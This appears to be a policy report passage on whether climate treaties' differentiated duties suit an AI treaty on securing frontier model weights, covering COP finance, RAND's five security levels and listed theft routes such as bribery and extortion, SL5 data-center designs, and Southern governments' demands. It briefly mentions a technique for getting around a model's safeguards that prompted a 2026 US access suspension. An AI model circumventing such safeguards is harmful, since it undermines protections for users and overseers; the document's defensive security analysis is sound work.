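The last three yearly conferences of the parties, or COPs, show how far apart developed and developing countries remain on money. At COP29 in Baku in 2024, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year by then from all public and private sources, according to Thwaites's *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (2026). The main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, had asked for $1.3 trillion a year by 2030, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Finance after COP29* (2025). The decision included the $1.3 trillion figure but did not require anyone in particular to pay it.

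At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, governments agreed to triple funding for *adaptation* (preparing for the effects of warming) by 2035, but did not specify the starting figure. Developing countries took it to be an earlier target of $40 billion a year, which would make the new target $120 billion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that even tripling the money would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs (Global Issues, *COP31*, 2026).

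COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, did not settle the figure. Negotiators were working from a text with 123 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Three days before the conference ended, the presidency replaced it with a two-page version, described in Carbon Brief's *Slimmed-down climate finance text lands, with most substance gone* (2026). The presidency cut the developing countries' proposal to divide the bill among developed countries and the developed countries' proposal to make wealthier developing countries pay too. The remaining text was mostly a schedule of submissions and reports for 2027 and 2028.

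The conference ended on November 22, 2026, two days late, without its main political agreement. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blamed the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They reported that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. By their account, Panama, Fiji and some other small or poor states sided with the EU on fossil fuels, so developing countries did not vote as a bloc on emissions even though they largely agree about finance.

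Governments still agreed on 36 other items, according to the conference's presidency in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of these agreements moves the Adaptation Fund, a small fund created under the Kyoto Protocol, entirely to the Paris Agreement and gives developing countries a majority on its board.

### Who counts as poor

Lemmet writes that the donor countries in Annex II held nearly two-thirds of the world's wealth in 1992 and now hold about a third. The annexes have changed little, although she writes that they have not changed. Several European countries joined Annex I, and Turkey persuaded the other parties to remove it from Annex II in 2002. No country outside Europe has moved from the developing group to Annex II.

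The OECD's tables list 21 countries and territories that the UNFCCC still treats as developing but that no longer qualify for ordinary development aid, or never did. They include Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Israel and South Korea. A country leaves the aid list once its income per person has stayed above a set threshold for three years. The UNFCCC has no such rule, so a government would have to volunteer for stricter duties, and perhaps financial obligations, in return for little but goodwill.

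Donors have found ways around this. The OECD counts every EU member as a developed country, including Poland and Romania, so a country can become a donor by joining the EU. Others pay without accepting the label. Developing countries' shares in the development banks accounted for $20.8 billion of those banks' climate finance in 2024, and *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the “Usual Suspects”* (Higgins, 2026) tracked $102 billion from countries outside the traditional donor group. Countries such as South Korea and China can give voluntarily and stop whenever they like.

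Lemmet, a former French ambassador for the environment, wants to replace the old categories. In her paper for FERDI, a French institute for development research, she proposes two changes. The richest and highest-emitting developing countries would gradually stop receiving climate finance, which would leave more for the poorest even if the budget stayed the same. Countries with large climate responsibilities and incomes similar to those of the historical donors would start paying. She estimates that the number of contributors could more than double if income per person were the only criterion.

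The choice of test would determine which countries pay. China's income per person is about half that of Greece, the poorest remaining Annex II country. An income threshold set at Greece's level would add Singapore and Qatar but leave out China, the world's largest emitter.

A test based on past emissions is just as open to dispute. Lemmet reproduces UN figures in which China and the EU each account for 12 percent of carbon dioxide emissions since 1850. Divided by current population, however, historical emissions are nearly 1,600 tonnes per person for the United States, about 670 for the EU, 210 for China and 60 for India. Countries' shares also depend on whether forest clearance is counted. The UN figures include it, and they put the least developed countries' share of historical emissions at 4 percent. Rajamani notes that this share is 0.4 percent in the figures used by the International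 Court of Justice, which cover only fossil fuels and industry. She also observes that states have spent three decades discussing criteria for sharing the effort and have agreed on very little.

Lemmet writes from the donors' side, and her argument that European budgets are near their limit will not persuade a government that has waited years for promised money. But her point about the lists is hard to dispute. An AI treaty would have to settle its test for poverty, and the date for reviewing it, before anyone knew which states would benefit, because a government that already holds an exemption has every reason to keep it.

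### How much did differentiation cause?

Developing countries would probably not have joined a treaty that bound everyone equally. They refused binding limits throughout the Kyoto years, and in Berlin in 1995 they agreed to negotiate only if they were exempt. No greenhouse gas treaty without differentiation exists for comparison, so this judgment rests on what governments said they would accept. The Paris Agreement is weak evidence to the contrary, because it drew pledges from China and India with much softer differentiation. But it also let every country choose its own target, which may better explain why they took part.

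Free-riding may also have caused the poor results. Suppose a country can cut a million tonnes of emissions for $50 million, and the cut would prevent $150 million of damage around the world. If 2 percent of that damage would have fallen on the country itself, it would be spending $50 million to save itself $3 million. The country would lose from a cut that benefits the world overall, whether the country is rich or poor and whichever list it is on.

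Free-riding explains several things that differentiation does not. Canada had a binding target and gave it up when meeting it became expensive. The United States obtained most of what the Byrd-Hagel resolution demanded of developing countries and then left the Paris Agreement twice. Donors are reducing their aid although no developing country has received a new exemption. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also gives poorer countries easier terms, and it succeeded, so differentiation alone does not make a treaty fail.

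Differentiation still did some harm in the climate regime. It let production move to countries without targets, gave opponents in rich countries a popular argument, and left China without a binding limit in the years when its emissions grew fastest. Kyoto's negotiators could have avoided some of this harm by setting an income level at which a country's exemption would end.

Many developing states instead attribute the results to rich states' failure to provide the full assistance, and on this view nobody can say that assisted duties failed. They accepted duties in 1992 on the understanding that richer states would pay. The $100 billion came two years late, much of it as loans, and by one careful count donors paid only about 60 percent of the public money they reported for 2024. In Völkerrechtsblog, the law student Anandita Uppal argues that putting off the larger sums until 2035 risks continuing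 a cycle of broken promises.

That reply is strongest for the poorest countries, which received the least outside money and depend on it for sea walls and drought plans. It explains less about emissions, because the least developed countries produced only 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2023, and paying them in full would hardly have changed the total. China produced ten times as much and was rich enough by then to pay for its own power stations.

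## What would securing frontier weights demand of a poorer state?

How hard a custody duty would be for a poor state to meet depends on which attackers the state has to keep out. Many ordinary companies would already meet a treaty standard that required protection only against casual hackers, but even the richest AI companies would still be preparing to meet one that required protection against the best foreign intelligence services.

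### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies about protecting model weights. It then proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, and listed what it considered the minimum measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
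|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Good everyday practice, such as logins that need a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Guarded data centers, encrypted storage, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very few people with access to the weights, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
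| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state hacking groups | Limits built into the hardware, staff with experience of intelligence agencies, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. No level guarantees security, and RAND claimed only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most of the operations it is meant to stop.

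RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Strength against one does not make up for weakness against another, so a host with excellent encryption could still lose a model through a badly vetted technician. A government that can afford only some of the defenses therefore gets poor value for its money.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offered its lists as rough benchmarks and did not say which models need which level. Treaty negotiators would have to decide that, and their choice would matter more to a poor host than almost anything else in the treaty.

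The step from SL3 to SL4 may be the hardest for such a host. A country is likely to have some people who can handle the criminals and dishonest employees that SL3 guards against, because its banks and telephone companies face them too. SL4 requires a security team with experience countering intelligence agencies, and people with that experience have often gained it in a powerful state's intelligence services.

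Poorer countries can mount attacks too. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. States also reuse the tools they develop, so each further attack costs them much less. A host state has to pay for its defenses whether or not anyone attacks.

### What the highest level involves

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, works with engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data center firms to turn the top security level, SL5, into a usable standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and knowledge of techniques years ahead of anything public. The standard is meant to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months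 of deciding to do so.

Under the draft, the computers used to develop and run the most sensitive models have no connection to outside networks. The weights stay in *weight enclaves*, the most restricted part of this isolated network. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and a physical limit controls how fast data can leave it. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection can carry one megabyte a second, even an intruder who had beaten every other defense would need about 23 days to copy them out.

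The buildings would follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, with shielding to stop radio signals from leaking out. Staff would go through five tiers of vetting, and nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas. The AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer. Current commercial chips do not fully do this, and manufacturers need years to add that protection.

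Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take longest to prepare, because an owner cannot add them at short notice. A government that builds an ordinary data center first and plans to secure it when money allows might therefore have to rebuild much of the site. A small or poor buyer also has little influence over what chip manufacturers design.

The draft is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, and it covers developing models and running them internally. A data center in a poor country would more likely run models that answer questions from the public, which requires a connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, and that serving customers at that level would need further research.

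RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for sites that run trained models at SL5. Its main features are strict separation between parts of the system, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says such a center can be built today with proven technology and recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes. Because the center would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

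A poor state that paid for SL5 might therefore get a building unsuited to the customers it wanted to serve. A rich state would have the same problem. Developers may respond by keeping any model that needs SL5 at very few sites close to home. If so, the practical question for most poor states is whether they could host a less sensitive model at SL3 or SL4.

### What a company cannot bring with it

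A foreign company that opens a data center in a poor country can bring its own money, equipment and engineers. It would probably pay for most of the protection, and the host government could make this a condition of the license. But governments have to provide some of the protection.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They want governments to share intelligence about attackers, develop suitable ways of vetting staff, and pay for security that companies cannot justify commercially. They disclose that several of them work for firms that could profit from these recommendations. But Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help.

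The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI highest for importance. The United States can threaten a thief with sanctions or retaliation. Few poor states can make a comparable threat against a great power, and no equipment supplier can sell them that ability.

Other threats come from conditions around the site. The 38 attack methods RAND lists include extortion, armed break-ins and military takeovers. The same bribe from a foreign agency is worth more years of pay where wages are low. A company can reduce that risk by raising salaries and giving fewer people access to the weights, but it cannot protect itself against a coup.

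The host's own intelligence service may also be a threat. RAND warned that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A custody duty would require a government to restrain its own spies as well as stop foreign ones. Restraining its own spies costs little money, and a rich government may find it as difficult as a poor one does.

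### Why small sites pay more

RAND wrote that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. The burden on a poor state depends on which costs are *fixed*, meaning they stay roughly the same whatever the size of the site.

Several of the measures above are largely fixed:

- designing a secure site and getting it approved
- shielded rooms and controlled entrances for a minimum installation
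- a security team on duty at all hours
- a system for vetting and monitoring staff
- specialists who regularly try to break in

Other costs, such as those of protected chips, shielded cabinets and fencing, grow with the size of the site. Designing a more secure chip is a fixed cost for the manufacturer, which can spread it across buyers around the world.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fixed costs of protecting a frontier model come to $100 million. This would add 0.25 percent to the cost of a company's $40 billion site, but 50 percent to the cost of a government's $200 million national cluster, bringing the government's total to $300 million.

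| Site | Cost without security | Fixed security | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial site | $40 billion | $100 million | 0.25% |
| National cluster | $200 million | $100 million | 50% |

The true fixed cost of security could be much higher or lower, but its share of the total would still be 200 times larger at the smaller site, because that site costs 200 times less. If fixed security cost only $10 million, it would be 0.025 percent of the cost of a $40 billion site and 5 percent of the cost of a $200 million site. To bring a fixed cost of $100 million down to 1 percent, the government would need a $10 billion site.

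A poorer state cannot secure frontier weights by buying half the protection for a smaller cluster. The weights take up only terabytes, so a full copy can fit on its national cluster just as it can at a giant site.

In this example, the percentage that fixed security adds to a site's cost depends on the size of the site, not on national income. Luxembourg would face the same 50 percent on a $200 million cluster, though it could pay more easily. If a foreign company built a $40 billion site in a poor country, fixed security would add the same 0.25 percent as anywhere else. A rule that gave poorer countries lighter duties would therefore cover some sites that can easily afford full protection.

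### Custody duties and general duties

Most poor states would pay none of this, because they are not host states and would owe no custody duty. Hosting a frontier model is optional, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate duty to limit emissions would immediately affect farms, power stations and traffic in all of them.

A state that holds only open-weight models would not owe a custody duty either. RAND excluded such models from its scale because securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public. A government could run only these models on a national cluster and leave the vetting and shielded rooms to others.

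The general duties would still take some work. Prosecutors would need training in weight theft, and an office would have to handle incident reports and requests from other governments. The state would also need a way to learn whether it was hosting protected weights, since a company could put a copy of a model on rented computers in an existing data center. The state could require operators to register protected weights before they arrive. Even this work may strain a small government, but it costs very little compared with defending a site against a foreign intelligence service.

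A custody duty mostly burdens poor states by making it harder for them to host weights, so they lose an opportunity rather than money. How much that loss matters depends on what they would gain by having the weights at home, since people can also use a model over the internet from a data center abroad.

### Why a poor state might want to host

People in poor countries use AI far less. In some countries more than half the population uses it, but Bengio and colleagues say the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their assessment, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data essential for India and the Global South.

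A government with a national AI program may want computers in its own country so that it can offer cheap computing time to universities and new companies, keep hospital and tax records under its own laws, and train local engineers. Much of this work needs only small or open-weight models. The security barrier matters when the government also wants the most capable closed models to run inside its borders.

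The strongest argument for local control is that access to foreign models can end without warning. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive requiring the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, though its other models stayed available.

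Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government had not accused anyone of stealing the weights.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The government withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns before lifting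 the controls, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Customers everywhere lost access, including those in the United States and other rich countries, but the first to get it back were American. A health ministry in Africa that had built a service on Mythos 5 would have had no say in the decision and would not have known when access would return.

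A local data center would not have solved this, because the directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were and Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy in Nairobi too. To keep its service running, the host state would have needed weights it could run without Anthropic's help, and it would have had to be willing to defy American export law. A developer has little reason to hand over a copy on those terms. The episode therefore supports using open-weight or locally developed models more than it supports hosting an American company's closed ones.

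Hosting frontier weights has a more modest advantage in ordinary times. It can give users quicker answers, keep their data in the country and bring in investment. A government has to set these benefits against the cost of securing the weights, and it may reasonably decide that a data center running open-weight models gives it most of what it wants.

### Weight security in rules and proposals

The US briefly had an export rule that covered model weights and treated groups of countries differently. The Commerce Department issued it, the *AI Diffusion rule*, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, which it identified by how much computation was used to train them. Open-weight models were exempt.

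The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could expect to be refused chips. All other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy, and data centers there had to meet security conditions to get easier access. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

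This approach differentiated between countries by trust instead of means. Kenya was in the middle group with Singapore and Switzerland, two of the world's richest countries. None of the 18 allies was poor. A poor country therefore faced stricter terms than Germany, whereas the climate treaties would have given it easier ones. The American approach treated a copy of a model as more dangerous in a country that the United States trusted less, and it offered no money to improve security there.

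A more ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research, and bring AI chips under international monitoring.

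Securing weights plays only a small part in the draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary*, which covers all fifteen articles, mentions security standards at monitored facilities under Article VII, on checking how chips are used, but describes no separate article on protecting weights from theft. This fits the treaty's purpose, since Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent anyone from training more dangerous models. They accept that people will keep using existing models, many of which are already public.

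The main duties in the draft do not vary with a country's wealth. Under Article V, each party has 120 days to find its larger groups of AI chips and gather them in declared facilities. Article VII allows different methods of verification at different sites, depending on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Under Article VI, the treaty's leading members consider the risk that a country seeking to buy chipmaking equipment will divert it or leave the treaty.

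Under Article III(5), only members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's regular budget. The Council would start with the United States and China, so these two producer states would initially fund the shared institutions and poorer members would pay nothing toward them. Scher and colleagues do not present this as CBDR-RC, and it may have as much to do with power as with fairness, since the two states would also control the budget and hold vetoes.

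Scher and colleagues also suggest attracting members with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would have difficulty buying AI chips. Access to the technology would give a poor state a reason to join, but it would still have to follow the rules for handling it.

Those rules would reach further into poor countries than a custody duty would. The draft applies to any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university in a poor country would exceed that limit with three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. It would have to declare them and accept inspections, even if it had never held a frontier model.

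## Who wants the principle applied to AI, and do their reasons reach security?

Groups from developing countries have begun asking governments to apply CBDR to AI, and some scholars and policy institutes have made similar proposals. They mostly want money, computing power and a say in the rules. None asks for permission to guard frontier models less carefully, although some of their demands could make those models harder to guard.

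### What civil society in the South asked for

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance made the most explicit request for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in a joint statement on July 3, 2026, three days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil-society organizations from the Global South, and the Alliance is a network of 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America. One of their five demands was to apply CBDR "in international AI cooperation".

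CIPESA (2026), an African internet policy group that belongs to the Alliance, published the full text. The coalitions call AI's harms to people and the environment a common concern. They argue that the rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from South to North and leave developing countries unable to build their own digital infrastructure and institutions. As a remedy, they want global commitments to fund AI infrastructure and models led by communities in the South.

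This resembles the duty to pay that the UNFCCC places on Annex II countries. Elsewhere in the statement, the coalitions call for common rules, including a "globally agreed minimum floor" for decent work and a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition. They do not ask for any lighter duties, such as an exemption from the moratorium for poor governments, and they do not mention model theft.

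Their reasons also differ from the contribution ground in climate law, which concerns damage to something everyone shares. The coalitions object mainly to an unfair exchange, in which the South supplies cheap labor, minerals, land, energy and water to the AI industry and gets little control or profit in return. If they are right, the South has a claim to a larger share of the proceeds, but that doesn't affect how well anyone should guard a model.

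The coalitions do not say who should pay. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, interprets them as calling for responsibilities to be divided between developed and developing countries. That division would make China a recipient under the UNFCCC's lists, yet the coalitions blame "US and Chinese transnational corporations" for the present order. A payment rule based on that blame would charge both producer states, the US and China.

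### Finance, open models and technology transfer

The South Centre, a Geneva-based organization of developing-country governments, made similar requests without mentioning CBDR. The seven priorities in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) include control over national data that companies use for training, money from a proposed Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, and a substantial role for poorer countries in setting standards and safety approaches.

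In April, the South Centre had also asked the Dialogue to look for "common baselines" on AI safety and trust, in its *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). A common baseline is close to the opposite of a lighter duty for some countries. The South Centre also wants rules that work together without being identical, so that countries can try approaches that suit local conditions. A lawyer could stretch this into an argument for letting countries secure model weights to different levels, but the South Centre does not make it.

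Two of the South Centre's requests would still affect security. The first is for governments to promote open-source AI, which would let poor countries run models without owing a custody duty. This works only for models that are safe enough to publish. The second, mandatory technology transfer, is riskier. If it covered the weights of closed frontier models, every country that received a copy would become a host state. The South Centre wants training and technical assistance to accompany any transfer, and a treaty could require that this support cover security.

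### Proposals that borrow from climate treaties

A group of experts led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge makes a more general call for differentiated duties in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They propose assigning obligations by development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation". As precedents, they cite CBDR in the UNFCCC and trade rules that give developing countries easier terms. They complain that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on decisions.

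The proposal's literal wording could cover weight security. But the same experts warn of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk, just as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. They do not explain how to combine this warning with obligations that vary by development level. One way would be to add duties for countries at higher levels without removing any for those at lower levels, and the experts do want the leading developers to take responsibility for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models.

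Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, come closest to proposing a delay. The two Fudan University researchers oppose imposing one compliance framework on all Southern countries, because a government without a basic data protection law might use up its few experts' time on paperwork. Under their proposal, countries with little capacity would begin with data protection, public procurement and training for regulators. They would then build local-language datasets and share tools with their neighbors, and turn to high-risk systems and model evaluation only in a third phase.

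This order is sensible for a government buying software for schools, but it would be dangerous if weight security waited for the third phase and a frontier model arrived during the first. Cai and Guan's own spending plan makes this possible. They want each region to have at least one shared computing center with at least 10,000 high-end AI chips, enough to run frontier models. Within three years, they would also place at least three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries, though it takes about five people to staff a single guard post day and night.

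Cai and Guan also want contracts with foreign suppliers to let the host country's regulators audit model weights. Auditors could improve security by checking the locks, access logs and staff vetting. But if they could handle the weights, a spy would have more people to bribe, and even SL3 depends on giving very few people access. A contract could instead let auditors query the model and inspect the site without giving them access to the weights.

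Other proposals borrow only the parts of the climate regime that help developing countries. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* suggests a center for AI training and technical assistance, modeled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* recommends phased implementation, accommodations for developing nations and technical assistance. It also favors separate arrangements for separate fields, which would allow stricter rules for weight security than for, say, AI in schools.

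In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes an agreement that includes "protection of model weights" alongside incident reporting and independent testing. She would take regular updates and broad participation from the Paris Agreement, and testing, limits and verification from nuclear control. Her requirements become stricter as models become more dangerous. She does not adopt CBDR. Developing economies would have a voice in the agreement, but she does not suggest a lower standard of weight protection for them.

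### What governments said at the UN

The same demands for access and influence came up when world leaders met at the UN in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by 11 governments. None of the passages it quotes concerns stolen models or asks for easier safety rules because a country is poor. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance, but his reason was economic freedom.

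Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, made the sharpest objection to putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said, and he listed health care, farming and education among the things AI could transform. He objected to keeping the technology from Africans out of fear, and a government can hold that view and still want its AI servers well secured.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. A country that developed frontier models would have its own weights to protect and could no longer say that others had created the hazard. India seems to see no conflict between that right and security commitments, since two months later it signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology.

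Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He was talking about the speed of development, but the same worry applies to security. If a few rich states wrote a treaty requiring SL5 even for models that criminals could do little with, only those states could host the models.

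Dar's warning suggests three tests for a security standard. The standard should apply as strictly to sites in Virginia as to sites in Karachi, someone other than a competitor should decide who has met it, and a poor country that meets it should be allowed to host. The American AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have failed these tests, because it sorted countries by how far the US government trusted them.

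### Rules for the most dangerous systems only

Daniel Stauffacher wants rules that depend on the AI system. His paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), starts from the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, including extra capital and closer supervision, and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. Regulators identify these banks partly by size and partly by judging their complexity, their ties to other banks, and how hard they would be to replace.

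Stauffacher would do the same for AI in three layers. A small set of binding rules would cover the loss of human control over frontier systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second layer, states would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports. Everything else, from data policy to industrial strategy, would stay with national governments.

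The binding rules would apply only to models that took more than a set number of operations to train and had also shown abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Stauffacher would set the threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. He wants it reviewed regularly because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Without these reviews, a very capable model trained with fewer operations than the threshold would fall outside the rules.

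His principle is that "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". He thinks rivals such as the United States and China could accept such rules because both would have the same obligations. His list of extreme risks does not include theft, but a thief who can remove a model's safeguards can misuse it, so weight security would fit into the binding layer. In that layer, the principle would also rule out a lower security standard for a copy of the model held in a poor country.

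The banking precedent is less uniform than Stauffacher's account suggests. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, required the largest global banks to hold enough capital and debt to absorb their own losses if they failed. Most had to meet the initial requirement by 2019, but the four banks from emerging economies, all Chinese, had until 2025. The final standard was the same for every bank.

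Stauffacher expects poorer states to want something in return for accepting binding rules. He argues that most nations will refuse if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. Many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise, so he wants the help with AI to be funded and to arrive early.

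He proposes helping countries adapt open models, pooling computing power by region, and treating open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities published with its weights, data and training method. None of this requires sending closed frontier weights to poor countries, so producer states could offer considerable access in return for consent without creating many more sites where weights must be guarded.

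### Doubts about the climate comparison

Some writers think climate policy is a poor guide to AI. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions, because each sees AI as central to its rivalry with the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster and affects competition more immediately. The promised $100 billion in climate finance arrived two years late. If money for AI security were that late, the model it was meant to protect could already have been stolen or become obsolete.

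The blogger act65 (2025) also objects, in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, that most cooperation problems get easier with time because the damage becomes visible and countries see that they would gain by working together. With very advanced AI, act65 argues, the incentive to break an agreement does not fade in this way. Weight theft may be especially hard to learn from, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

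Poorer countries could also reuse an argument about growth from climate policy. Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (2023), trace how the belief that cutting carbon would hold back growth shaped the climate negotiations, then ask what would happen if Southern governments decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. They are mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control, but they also think that countries such as India could matter as hosts of the data centers where companies build it. They suggest measures to keep these countries from becoming "weak links for AI safety".

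A country that cuts its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit, but a producer state that pays to stop a rival from stealing its best model gets a large part. This difference favors cooperation on weight security, because the producer state may be more willing to fund guards in Nairobi than wind farms there. But it also has the cheaper option of forbidding its companies to send the weights to Nairobi at all.

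Josephine Schwab draws a different lesson from the climate regime. She thinks the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. For AI, she proposes tying membership in an agreement to something valuable, such as access to markets. A treaty on weight security could make membership a condition of hosting model weights, so that a state that left would have to give them up.

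The reasons behind CBDR might hold even if the Paris Agreement is a bad template for an AI treaty, so objections to the climate comparison do not settle whether the principle belongs in one. Four of those reasons could apply to the security of model weights.

### Contribution: who created the hazard

Producer states did more to create the risk of weight theft, since there would be few frontier weights to steal without their developers. But a new host adds another place to steal them from, and its copy is as complete as the original.

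The copy of the model needs the same protection wherever it came from, but how much the host country adds to the security risk depends on why the copy is there. If an American company opens a data center in Kenya to win more African customers, the company and its home state have good reason to pay for the security. If Kenya instead passed a law requiring the company to run the model locally, Kenya would have chosen the extra exposure and would have a weaker claim to outside funding.

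A defender of lighter duties could reply that latecomers should not face a stricter standard than the pioneers, who escaped these rules. American developers served the public for years without SL5 security, which RAND considered not yet possible in 2024, just as Britain industrialized without a limit on coal.

The argument from past contribution is strong for emissions, because the atmosphere can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before it warms dangerously, and early emitters used up a large part of that allowance. Early AI developers did not use up any comparable allowance by being careless with their weights. A country that wants a model as weak as those early ones can download a better one today without owing any custody duty. A country that wants a far more dangerous model should protect it as well as anyone else would. Past contribution is therefore a reason for producer states to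 pay, but not a reason to hold latecomers to a lower security standard.

### Capacity: what a poor state can do

A state cannot have a duty to do something impossible, and the International Court of Justice took a state's means into account when it judged due diligence on climate. But holding frontier weights, unlike emitting greenhouse gases, is optional. A custody duty requires a state to protect the weights to the required standard or not hold them, and even the poorest state can choose not to hold them.

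However, poor countries that decline to host data centers remain dependent on computers abroad. This exposes them to other countries' wars and to decisions like the American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Stauffacher recounts that attacks on large data centers in the Gulf that same month disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighboring states that had no part in the fighting.

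That is a good argument for helping them host securely, but it only weakly supports letting them host insecurely, since a foreign spy could steal the model and use it against the host's own banks and power stations. They could also get much of the independence they want by running open models on local machines.

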